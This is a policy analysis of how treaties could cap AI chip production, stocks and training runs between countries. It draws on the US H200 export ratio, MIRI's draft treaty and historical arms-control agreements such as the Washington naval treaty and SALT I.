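A production cap does not limit the use of chips already in data centres. If every factory had stopped making AI chips at the end of 2025, the world would still have had about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 125 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. The owners could have kept training larger models by moving chips from other work.

The stock would shrink only as chips wore out, and owners would have a strong reason to keep them running. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip to train frontier models about four years after its release. They stop because better chips replace it, which would no longer happen under a ban. The current shortage is already keeping older chips in use. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reports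 that Meta will run some older data centres for longer than planned because it can't get enough new servers.

However, most of the world's AI chips are very new. If the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and chips rarely wear out, the share less than a year old is:

**share under a year old = 1 − 1/*g***

If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, chips sold in the past year make up 1 − 1/3.3, or 70%, of it. Epoch AI's sales data give the same share, since 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 were sold that year. The slower, more recent growth rate reduces the share only a little, to 64% at the end of 2026 if sales that year are 2.5 times those of 2025.

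Stopping production a year earlier would therefore have prevented most of today's computing power from existing. The table extends both growth rates into the future:

| Production stops at the end of | Stock if it grows 3.3× a year | Stock if yearly sales grow 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 66 million | 55 million |
| 2027 | 218 million | 143 million |
| 2028 | 719 million | 361 million |

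The figures for 2028 are probably too high. The last column implies that the world would buy about 219 million H100-equivalents that year, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the stock, to make just under 100 million. Factories may also be unable to keep up. CNAS describes chip production as the tightest limit on AI companies' growth in 2026, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

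Even so, each month of delay in stopping production at the end of 2026 would add around 8% to 10% to the world's stock. Wear and tear would take far longer to reverse that growth. Suppose that 10% of chips leave service every year (an invented figure) and use the lower growth estimate. If production stopped at the end of 2027 instead of 2026, the stock would take nine years to fall back to the 55 million that the earlier stop would have left.

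A production cap is much more useful early than late. It can prevent a large increase in computing power, but governments that wait until they think the existing stock of chips is dangerous will need another rule to control that stock.

### Other countries' factories

The United States and China could not cap production on their own, because most AI chips are made elsewhere. A typical Nvidia chip has a logic die from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and both depend on equipment from other countries. BlueDot lists ASML in the Netherlands and three Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Advantest, as suppliers of equipment that chip factories need. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and plans five more factories there, but its main factories are still in Taiwan.

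Negotiators would also have to decide whose allowance each chip uses up. They could go by the location of the factory, the nationality of the designer or the country that receives the chip:

| Chip | By factory | By designer | By recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip made in Taiwan for a data centre in Texas | Taiwan | United States | United States |
| Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold to China | Taiwan | United States | China |
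| Huawei chip packaged in China around a die from Taiwan | China or Taiwan | China | China |

The third row describes the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025. Engineers who took one apart found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies.

A limit on production in each country's own factories would hardly restrict the United States, which relies mainly on factories abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The limit would not reliably restrict China either if China could import enough chips. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that if Nvidia sold three million H200 chips to China in 2026, the country would gain more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

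A rule that limits only who can receive chips doesn't limit how many are made, since factories can sell the same number to someone else. According to CNAS, when uncertainty about American rules held up sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia reassigned some of its manufacturing slots at TSMC to Rubin chips for American customers. The Rubin chips were more powerful than the ones they replaced. An agreement therefore has to limit total output if it is meant to slow the growth of the world's stock of chips. If it is also meant to keep a balance between two countries, it has to limit what each of them receives as well, which is close to a cap on national stocks.

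The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore have to take part, and they would lose a lot of money. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. Neither the United States nor China recognises Taiwan as a state, so it could hardly join a treaty in the ordinary way. TSMC might have to accept inspectors under a separate arrangement.

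Foreign manufacturers have followed American rules before. The export controls of December 2024 effectively ended HBM sales to China, although two of the three companies that make HBM are South Korean. But those companies soon sold almost everything to American chip designers instead. A worldwide cap would cost them more than the export controls did, because they would have no other buyers for the HBM they could no longer sell. They would find it harder to refuse the United States and China together than either one alone, but the two governments might also have to compensate them.

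### MIRI's factory monitoring

MIRI's draft treaty would monitor chip production without capping it. Its notes suggest that inspectors start with HBM, logic dies and the later steps, including packaging, testing and server assembly, and also track important equipment such as EUV machines. The aim is for every new chip to go to a place where inspectors can watch it. MIRI thinks this is feasible because most AI chips use a manufacturing process that probably only two or three TSMC plants support.

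Under the draft, sales of chips between member countries would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking equipment would have no such presumption in their favor. A chip is typically useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. MIRI is particularly worried that a country might join, build up its own chip industry with other members' help, and then leave. Countries outside the treaty could not buy chips or equipment from members, which would give them a reason to join. They could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, unless members forbade that too.

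MIRI prefers to let AI chip production continue and to control the danger by monitoring how people use the chips. If monitoring production and stopping smuggling proved infeasible, it would fall back on banning new AI chips altogether. MIRI acknowledges that a ban would also prevent all uses of those chips outside AI research and development, which might include running existing models for doctors, teachers or businesses.

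A total ban would be easier to verify than a numerical cap, because any new AI chip would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a packaging plant had made 10 million chips or 11 million. They would also have fewer chips to trace, because smugglers could only draw on the existing stock. But MIRI notes that someone would still have to check that factories had shut down or were making only other kinds of chips. The ban would also leave existing chips in place, so MIRI's cap on training runs would still be necessary.

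Governments could allow a limited number of new chips for approved purposes, rather than full production or a total ban. That would keep some of the benefits but bring back the problem of counting chips and lead to arguments about who deserved them.

### Chips for phones, cars and games

A common objection is that the factories that make AI chips also make chips for other products, so a careless limit could do a great deal of harm. TSMC's advanced production lines make processors for phones and personal computers, and the companies that make HBM also supply ordinary memory for cars and game consoles. CNAS notes that the chip shortage after the COVID-19 pandemic cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021, as cars sat unfinished for lack of chips worth a few dollars.

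The objection is strong against a cap on lithography machines or on all advanced wafers, but much weaker against a cap on packaging, because phones and cars don't use the kind of packaging that AI chips need. A cap on packaging could even help other industries by freeing capacity. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so for every gigabyte of HBM that a cap prevented, factories could in principle make three or four gigabytes for phones and computers.

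Those industries are short of memory now because of AI. According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the personal computer market to shrink by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Those industries' customers would probably gain from a limit on AI chips. However, memory makers would first have to convert production lines, and some might build less new capacity if they expected lower demand.

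Inspection is harder because AI chips share factories with other chips. Inspectors would see confidential designs for products the treaty doesn't cover, and companies such as Apple would object. A factory that switched its lines from AI chips to phone chips could switch back if the agreement collapsed. AI's share of advanced logic production was around 11% in 2024 and 2025, and it is likely to grow as Nvidia's Rubin moves to a newer process on which TSMC is already short of capacity.

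MIRI argues in its notes that inspectors can easily identify AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. These criteria work for most of today's chips, but Huawei's 950PR already doesn't meet the first, and under a cap, other designers would try to build AI chips that met neither. They could also make each chip weak enough to count as a consumer product and connect thousands of them, though such a system would be less efficient. The treaty would need a technical body to examine new designs before production and update the definition whenever a company found a way around it.

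## How freezes, ceilings, ratios and headroom work on each quantity

The same formula can preserve one country's lead over another, widen it or remove it, depending on which quantity it applies to. In an invented example, country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and adds 8 million a year, while country B has 1 million and adds 0.4 million a year. Each country makes its own chips, keeps all of them and, to begin with, never retires any. The largest model trained in A took 10^27 FLOP and the largest in B took 10^26. Each of those training runs would occupy about 3% of its country's chips for 90 days.

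A has 10 times as many installed chips as B but makes 20 times as many each year, so a treaty that froze stocks would treat B very differently from one that froze production.

### Freezes

Under a stock freeze, A stays at 10 million chips and B at 1 million, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1 for as long as both comply. Factories could still replace worn-out chips. If a fifth of the chips wore out every year, A would need 2 million new ones a year, a quarter of what it makes now, and B would need 0.2 million, half of what it makes now.

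Under a production freeze, A goes on adding 8 million a year and B 0.4 million:

| Years since the freeze | A's stock | B's stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 50 million | 3 million | 17 to 1 |
| 10 | 90 million | 5 million | 18 to 1 |
| 20 | 170 million | 9 million | 19 to 1 |

The longer the freeze lasts, the less the original stocks matter and the closer the ratio gets to 20 to 1. After five years, B would have 6% of A's computing power instead of 10%, though its government might have expected a freeze to preserve its position. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, China would like this freeze even less than a stock freeze. It might still be better for B than no agreement, because if both countries' production kept growing at the same rate, the ratio would approach 20 to 1 even sooner.

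The starting date matters a great deal when one side is growing quickly. If the talks took six months longer than planned, A would enter a stock freeze with 14 million chips and B with 1.2 million, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. A would have a reason to delay, and both would have a reason to install chips as fast as possible before the freeze.

A freeze on run size would hold A at 10^27 FLOP and B at 10^26. To write those numbers into a treaty, negotiators would have to learn them, and companies usually keep them secret. Even after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, outsiders have to guess the figures for its strongest ones. Researchers have the same problem. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which relies on estimates of training compute, and left out 2024 when fitting their forecast because that year's data were probably incomplete.

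To set the baseline for a freeze on training runs, inspectors could demand training records, but companies would have a reason to exaggerate, since a higher baseline would let them train larger models later. A company could also raise its baseline without falsifying records by starting an enormous run just before the deadline. Companies could inflate their baselines under stock and production freezes too, but inspectors can count chips after the fact, whereas they may be unable to reconstruct a year-old training run if the developer kept poor records.

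Negotiators would also have to decide whose largest run to freeze. If every company in A were limited to the size of A's largest run, A's weaker companies could catch up with its leader. If each company were limited to the size of its own largest run, the treaty would protect the leader from its domestic competitors, and a new company, which has no past runs, would have a limit of zero. Neither result has much to do with the balance between A and B.

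### Parity ceilings

Suppose instead that each country may make 2 million H100-equivalents a year. A would have to cut its production by three quarters, and B could raise its production fivefold. After five years A would have 20 million and B 11 million, so A's lead would have shrunk from 10:1 to less than 2:1.

B gets that result only if it can build the factories. If it stayed at 0.4 million chips a year, it would have 3 million after five years against A's 20 million, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1. B would still do much better than under a production freeze, because most of the change comes from A's cut.

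The effect of a parity ceiling on stocks depends even more on what B can make. With a ceiling of 10 million each, B would be allowed 9 million more chips, but its factories would need more than 22 years to make them, while A's could do it in about 14 months. The ceiling's value to B would therefore depend mainly on whether A would sell it chips, and a high ceiling would change little if A kept its export controls.

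A parity ceiling is the easiest formula to use for training runs because it needs no baseline, so companies don't have to reveal their past runs. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is a parity ceiling. With a higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, B could match the size of A's largest run immediately by using a third of its chips for 90 days. But A would keep its other advantages. It could do about 31 such runs at once, while B could do only three, and it could run ten times as many copies of the finished model.

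A ceiling well below both countries' past runs would still leave them unequal, at least if it allowed people to keep using older models, as MIRI's would. A would keep its model trained with 10^27 FLOP and B its model trained with 10^26, and neither could train a replacement that large. The ceiling would in effect freeze each country's best model at its existing size, and A would stay ahead until better algorithms allowed small new models to overtake the old ones.

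### What happens as chips wear out

So far no chips have left service, which makes a production cap look weaker than it is. Suppose that 20% of each country's chips retire every year. A larger stock then loses more chips each year, so it grows only until the losses equal the number of new chips:

**settled stock = yearly production ÷ yearly retirement rate**

With production frozen, A's stock would settle at 8 million ÷ 0.2, or 40 million, and B's at 0.4 million ÷ 0.2, or 2 million. The gap to those levels would shrink by a fifth each year, so each stock would get halfway there in about three years and 90% of the way in about ten.

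| Yearly production | Stocks after 5 years, no retirement | Stocks after 5 years, 20% retirement | Settled stocks, 20% retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 8 million, B 0.4 million | A 50 million, B 3 million | A 30 million, B 1.7 million | A 40 million, B 2 million |
| 2 million each | A 20 million, B 11 million | A 10 million, B 7 million | 10 million each |

With 2 million new chips a year, A would replace the 2 million it lost and stay at 10 million. Equal production would therefore have the same effect on A as a stock freeze, while B caught up. Retirement also means that B could not reach the parity ceiling on stocks without expanding its factories or importing chips, because at its present rate of production its stock would never exceed 2 million.

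Negotiators can't rely on a particular retirement rate, because owners decide when to replace their chips. If a production cap made new chips scarce and owners retired only 10% of their chips a year, stocks under the production freeze would settle at twice the level, 80 million for A and 4 million for B. A treaty meant to keep A below 40 million would need to limit its stock as well as its production.

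### Fixed ratios

If the ratio is 5 to 3 and A is held at 10 million H100-equivalents, B could have 6 million. A could then run about 67% more AI agents or experiments than B, because a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. Better algorithms would let each chip do more, but A would keep the same proportional lead if both countries had the same algorithms.

The same ratio matters much less for training runs. If A may use 10^27 FLOP, B may use 6 × 10^26. A model's capability rises slowly with training compute, and developers generally think in factors of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 5 and 3 is only about a fifth of a factor of ten. B could make up the difference by making its algorithms 67% more efficient, which would take under six months at the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress and between three and four months at the sixfold rate.

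| Ratio of run sizes | Time for B to match A's present model, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 5.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 36 to 1 | 3.3 years | 2 years |

A two-year lead for A would require a ratio of 9 to 1 at the threefold rate and 36 to 1 at the sixfold rate. B would be very unlikely to agree to that, and nobody knows the rate precisely enough to choose between the two.

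Finished models are also easy to copy, so a ratio on runs would stop mattering for any model that B stole or that a company in A published for anyone to download. B could also get some of the benefit of a larger run by distilling A's models. Removing A's lead in chips would require moving 2 million chips from A to B or building 4 million more for B.

These differences make run size a poor unit for sharing out power between countries, but run caps can still be useful. If the purpose is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, there is no obvious reason for A's limit to be higher than B's.

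If a treaty fixes the ratio of chip production, the ratio of stocks comes to match it only after a delay. If A may make 2 million chips a year and B 1.2 million, they will have 20 million and 7 million after five years if no chips are retired, which is still nearly 3 to 1. If 20% of chips are retired each year, their stocks would eventually settle at 10 million and 6 million, or 5 to 3. To preserve today's 10 to 1 ratio of stocks through production limits, a treaty that let A make 8 million chips a year would have to let B make 0.8 million, twice what B makes now.

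### An export rule with a ratio in it

The United States has used a fixed ratio to limit some of its chip exports to China since January 15, 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the Commerce Department, presumed it would refuse applications to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider such applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The chip's total processing performance, a measure the AI Diffusion Framework also used, must be below 21,000, about a third more than an H100's. A separate limit on how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory partly closes the gap that made the H20 attractive.

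One condition is a ratio. For each model of chip, the total processing performance exported to China and Macau may be at most half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count of American shipments runs from the model's first commercial delivery there to the date of the application:

**most that China and Macau may receive of a model = ½ × all US shipments of that model so far**

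This ratio applies to the running total of a flow, not to each year's sales. China could use its whole allowance in one year or spread it over five. Chips that Americans have scrapped still count, so the formula doesn't measure the stock in either country. Because each model has its own limit, China's total computing power could be far below half of America's. It could also be above half if Chinese factories made enough chips of their own.

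CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that the ratio would allow China 850,000 H200s, assuming that 85% of the roughly 2 million Nvidia had sold went to American customers. Including a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, would raise the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If officials also licensed every other type of chip that the rule newly allows, such as the H100, the total would be 2.3 million. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* put the limit for the H200 alone at around 1 million, assuming that American customers bought all 2 million.

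IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* notes that the ratio would allow China one more H200 for every two more that Nvidia ships to American customers, and that its figure of up to 900,000 leaves out future American sales. But American buyers moved on to better chips in early 2025, and their total purchases of the H200 have largely levelled off. CNAS therefore expects the allowance to stay close to its present level, which makes the ratio work almost like a fixed ceiling. If American computing power kept growing by about 3× a year while China's allowance stayed the same, the American lead would widen.

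The same 50% ratio would have the opposite effect if it applied to a chip that Americans were still buying in large numbers. McGuire calculates that extending the formula to Nvidia's newer GB300 could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. That would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000%, compared with relying only on Chinese chips. A treaty that used this kind of ratio would have to specify whether it covered one model, a generation of chips or all chips together, and that choice could matter more than the percentage.

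The ratio may not be the strictest condition. Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Memory and advanced packaging are already sold out, so CNAS thinks no exporter could credibly promise this. McGuire concludes that officials who applied the rule faithfully would probably block most or all exports. CNAS adds that the government can approve more than the ratio allows, or change the rule at any time. That makes the rule weaker than a treaty limit, which can't be changed without the other party's consent.

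By November 2026, the approvals were close to CNAS's estimate of the limit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed on November 19, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), officials granted the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The match could be a coincidence, since the approved chips may differ in speed.

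Far fewer chips have arrived. The committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began only in August, and the Chinese government was issuing its own licences for each import (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). China had decided to take fewer chips than the maximum set by the American ratio.

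Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

The 50% condition still appears to be in force. Another American rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists its main changes without mentioning the ratio. The November rule uses a fixed threshold, which doesn't rise when Americans buy more chips. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres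 count as one.

### Headroom as a schedule

Headroom needs a timetable, because a margin of 20% above present levels could mean 20% once, 20% every year, or 20% above whatever the largest existing run is at the time. The third version ties the limit to the frontier, and Kumar and Manning studied it as a way to decide which models governments should review. In their example, a regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute faces extra requirements.

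To compare this with fixed thresholds, they forecast how many models each would cover. They projected that compute used for AI would grow about 4.1× a year, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Year | All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of 10 of the largest |
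|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. A regulator that set its threshold relative to the frontier could therefore keep reviewing the largest models with a fixed staff and without adjusting the rule. The count near the frontier stays steady partly because Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing their training compute in the same proportions relative to the largest model. It would change if developers spread their compute among more small models or if one company moved far ahead. The 90% range for the number of models near the frontier in 2028 is 7 to 35.

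Kumar and Manning also checked their method against past years. For 2021, it gave a median of 9 models near the frontier and a 90% range of 5 to 34; the actual number was 19. Every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the 90% range for its year, but the ranges were wide, and they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

A threshold that follows the frontier would work badly as a cap. If nobody could exceed the largest run so far by more than 20%, each run at the limit would raise the limit by another 20%. If some developer finished such a run every month, the limit would grow 8.9× in a year (1.2^12). The compute in frontier runs has grown only about fivefold a year without a cap. Resetting the limit every three months, as in Kumar and Manning's example, would reduce its growth to 2.1× a year, but developers would still have a reason to do the largest run allowed in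 each period, whether or not they needed it.

The limit would also depend on companies reporting their largest runs truthfully. A developer that wanted a higher limit could exaggerate the size of its largest run, and one that was ahead could leave its largest run unreported to keep the limit low for competitors.

A schedule of dates and limits avoids these problems. If A's limit grew 20% a year from the starting date, it would rise from 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after five years, however large A's actual runs were. Everyone could plan for the increases, and inspectors would know every future limit. The drafters would still have to choose the rate without knowing how fast algorithms will improve, so they would probably want regular reviews.

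For stocks, a schedule that allows both countries the same percentage growth keeps the ratio between them but widens the absolute gap. At 20% a year, A would go from 10 million to 24.9 million chips in five years and B from 1 million to 2.5 million, so A's lead would grow from 9 million chips to 22 million. If the schedule instead allowed each country another 2 million chips a year, they would end with 20 million and 11 million, the same as under equal production without retirement. B would prefer equal amounts, while A would prefer equal percentages.

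A stock schedule also needs a rule for headroom that a country doesn't use. Suppose A may add 2 million chips a year but adds none for four years. If unused headroom carries forward, A could install 10 million chips in the fifth year, as long as its factories or warehouses could supply them, and B would have little time to respond. Limiting how much headroom each country can carry forward would prevent this, but it would also push countries to install chips before they needed them.

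Headroom lets stocks grow fastest when it applies to production. If both countries could raise production by 20% a year, A would make 20 million chips in the fifth year and B 1 million. If no chips were retired, their stocks would reach 81 million and 4.6 million, a ratio of 18 to 1. Both stocks would be well above what they would reach under a production freeze.

The table gives each country's limits under all twelve combinations. Parity ceilings and fixed ratios keep A at its current run size and stock but cut its production to 2 million chips a year. The last column also shows the stocks after five years, assuming no chips go out of use and both countries can make as many as they are allowed.

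| Formula | Largest run | Stock | Yearly production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A 10^27 FLOP, B 10^26 | A 10 million, B 1 million | A 8 million, B 0.4 million; stocks reach 50 and 3 million |
| Parity ceiling | 10^27 FLOP each | 10 million each | 2 million each; stocks reach 20 and 11 million |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | A 10^27 FLOP, B 6 × 10^26 | A 10 million, B 6 million | A 2 million, B 1.2 million; stocks reach 20 and 7 million |
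| Headroom of 20% a year, in year five | A 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, B 2.5 × 10^26 | A 24.9 million, B 2.5 million | A 20 million, B 1 million; stocks reach 81 and 4.6 million |

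## What earlier treaties learned from their choice of unit

No treaty has limited chips in any of these ways, but governments have limited warships, missiles, nuclear tests and industrial chemicals. Each time, negotiators had to choose whether to limit a single item, a total or a rate of production, and countries often expanded whatever the treaty did not limit. The parallels with compute are loose because chips improve every year, have mostly civilian uses, and give off nothing like a seismic wave or a gas that another country could detect from far away.

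### Battleships: all three limits at once

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were planning new battleships. Fanning (1994) writes in *Peace and Disarmament* that the United States could have afforded a naval race but Britain and Japan could not, and that a shared wish to save money was one of the main reasons for the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22.

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the treaty that five countries signed at the conference. The treaty applied all three kinds of limit to battleships and battlecruisers. No new ship could displace more than 35,000 tons, much as a run cap restricts the size of one model. Each country had a maximum total tonnage for its battle fleet, which resembles a stock cap. With a few exceptions, no country could start building these ships for ten years,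 which resembles a ban on new chips.

| Country | Maximum total | Number of 35,000-ton ships that fit | Ships kept at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 15 | 18 ships, 500,650 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | 15 | 22 ships, 580,450 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 9 | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |

France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons, enough for five ships. The 5:5:3 ratio between the three largest navies applied to the ships that would eventually replace the old ones, so Britain could start above its maximum. Britain also kept the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the limit for a new ship. MIRI's draft similarly lets people keep using large AI models from before the agreement.

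Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, describes the bargaining over the ratio of Japanese to American tonnage. American admirals wanted 50%, and Japan's navy wanted 70%. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed 60%, and Japan accepted in return for a ban on new naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The ratio was easy to apply, but Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that nobody had calculated it from what each country needed.

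Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake. It offended the Japanese and isolated the pro-Western leaders who had accepted it, while the ban on bases left Japan the strongest power in its own waters anyway. This history supports Salib's doubts about asking China to accept second place. A written ratio could do political harm even if it allowed China more chips than it would otherwise have.

The treaty did work as a limit on battleships, though. Countries scrapped dozens of ships, and Hall finds that the maximums largely determined the size of the battle fleets. The rules for scrapping were precise. Owners had six months to make the first ships unfit for war, which included removing all guns and ammunition, and 18 months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. A stock cap would need equally specific rules for chips that leave service.

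Battleships suited a treaty that was rarely reviewed. The parties could normally replace one only after 20 years, and they planned a conference on technical developments after eight. If algorithms improve threefold a year, one FLOP will achieve as much after eight years as about 6,600 do today (3^8), so a compute treaty would need far more frequent reviews.

The economics also differ, because battleships earned nothing and limiting them saved governments money, whereas AI chips bring in revenue. But the building holiday does show how a production ban can shrink an industry. Hall reports that British makers of naval guns and armour plate closed or merged until only one supplier remained, and the Admiralty had to keep it in business with a tiny amount of work. A ban on AI chips would probably affect suppliers of advanced packaging and HBM similarly, because they have few other customers.

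### Cruisers: a limit on each ship but not on the total

The Washington treaty also covered cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that protected or raided trade. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns of more than 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. Hall gives several reasons why the treaty set no total. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that Britain needed enough cruisers to guard its long trade routes, however many other countries had. France took a similar view. Most navies also still had plenty of small ships from the war, so omitting a total seemed harmless.

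Navies then built up to the limit. By 1926, Britain, Japan and the United States had 19 cruisers of 10,000 tons under construction and another 12 authorised or planned. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that the treaty created this type of ship, which nothing in European navies' experience of war had justified. These cruisers were slower than many of the light cruisers they would have to chase, and too weak to fight in a line of battleships. Countries wanted them because they were the most powerful cruisers the treaty allowed and because their rivals had them. By 1931 there were about 70, and they had pushed up overall naval spending.

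Negotiators at Geneva tried to extend the limits in 1927 and failed. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers finally agreed on totals. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* sets a separate maximum for each class of ship:

| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons | 146,800 tons | 108,400 tons | 60% |
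| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |

Separate totals for light and heavy cruisers let Britain have more light cruisers for its trade routes and the United States have more heavy ones. Hall judges that the two countries were close to a cruiser race in 1929, and that the London treaty kept their fleets largely unchanged until a new threat emerged in 1933–34.

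France and Italy stayed outside these totals. If an outsider's new ships threatened a party, that party could raise its own total, and the others could then raise theirs in proportion. The French and Italian fleets grew, but Britain never used this clause because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan. A compute treaty between the United States and China would face the same problem if a third country built up a large stock of compute.

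A cap on training runs without a cap on national stocks resembles the rule for cruisers, because it limits each run but not the total amount of compute. That may be acceptable if the treaty's only purpose is to stop any one model from becoming too powerful. The cruiser rule failed because governments wanted to end an expensive rivalry, and limiting the size of each ship could not do that.

Some countries also understated the size of their cruisers. Governments had to tell each other a new ship's displacement and dimensions, but they had no right to inspect it. Japan declared its *Nachi* class at 10,000 tons, but Hall cites reports that the ships were about 3,000 tons heavier, and a lower estimate of the excess is about 1,600 tons. Italy's *Zara* class was 1,300 to 1,700 tons over the limit. Once limits also applied to total tonnage, understating a ship's size left room for more ships. Japan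 declared the four ships of its *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons each, but they displaced about 11,000. Together they exceeded their declared tonnage by about 10,000 tons, more than the declared size of another ship of the class.

Errors of 13% to 30% would matter little for a cap on training runs. If algorithms improve threefold a year, using 30% more FLOP gives a developer about the same gain as waiting three months for better algorithms. But a developer could understate a training run by a far larger factor by hiding most of it. Navies couldn't have claimed that a cruiser was a tenth of its real size, because foreign officers could see it in harbour.

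### Missile launchers: a total that left out the warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit missile launchers, which they could count from space. Their interim agreement, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for five years. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

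The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the United States could keep 1,054 silos for long-range missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each extra tube had to replace an older launcher. Adding the silos to the starting number of tubes gives 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or 38% more.

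The freeze constrained the United States less than it appears from these numbers, because it did not limit warheads. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing from that May, projected that this would increase the land-based Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without new launchers. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers anyway. The Soviet Union later deployed multiple-warhead missiles too, and both countries' warhead totals rose while the launcher limits held.

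The agreement also did not ban long-range missiles on mobile land launchers, which would be hard to count. American negotiators wanted a ban, but according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet side replied that neither country had any such missiles, so a freeze should not apply to them. The United States could only declare that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

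The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), a draft of the next treaty, includes a limit on missiles with multiple warheads and a protocol for checking it. The two countries signed a later version in 1979, but it never entered into force. Because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, that version counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its owner had tested that type with them.

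A cap on the number of AI chips would repeat the mistake of SALT I, but a cap on H100-equivalents would avoid it. Counting each chip at its maximum rated speed follows the logic of the 1979 treaty, which assumed the most that the hardware could do. But better algorithms also let each chip do more, and no count of hardware includes them. These improvements may continue for years, while the number of warheads on a missile is limited by what it can lift.

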